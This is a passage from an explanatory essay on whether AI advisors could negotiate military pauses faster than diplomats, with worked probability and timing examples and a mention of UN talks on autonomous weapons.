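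An attacker could also offer a pause as cover, so a leader may want more evidence that her rival will respect it. Suppose she thinks he is 60 per cent likely to do so, and asks him to ground the refuelling aircraft he would need for a long-range attack. If an honest rival would agree 90 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 20 per cent, his agreement raises her estimate to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87 per cent. In the waiting game, she needed only 67 per cent to justify waiting when acting alone was worth 3.5.

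### Could two AI advisors agree on a pause in time?

AI advisors could negotiate a pause much faster than diplomats, but the leaders on both sides would still have to approve it. Suppose diplomats need six hours to settle the terms, both leaders then take the same 20 minutes to approve them, and the order takes 10 minutes to reach every unit. The pause begins after six and a half hours. If AI advisors settle the terms in one minute, it begins after 31 minutes.

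Whether that is fast enough depends on the fighting:

| Time between moves | Moves before the pause begins, with diplomats | With AI advisors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 6 |
| 5 seconds | 4,680 | 372 |

The advisors could probably stop a slow exchange of air strikes before the next raid, but they could not stop two automated systems that respond every five seconds or recall a missile that lands half an hour after launch.

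Waiting for the leaders' approval now takes up most of the time. Leaders could remove this delay by pre-delegating the decision to stop shooting, so that the advisors could order a pause themselves. A mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken strike. It could still be disastrous for the side that stopped if the other attacked, so ships and air defences would have to remain free to shoot down incoming missiles.

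For the fastest exchanges, governments would have to build the pause into the weapons beforehand. For example, both sides' border systems could hold fire for a minute after every fifth response unless a missile was approaching. Governments are far from agreeing on rules for such systems. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a pledge to discuss new rules for another two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

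AI advisors that negotiate fast may still not reach agreement quickly. A loyal advisor will try to get good terms for its own side, and two could trade thousands of offers while each waits for the other to give way. Their governments could avoid much of this by agreeing on a standard text in peacetime. The advisors would then have to settle only the starting time, the area and the forces covered.
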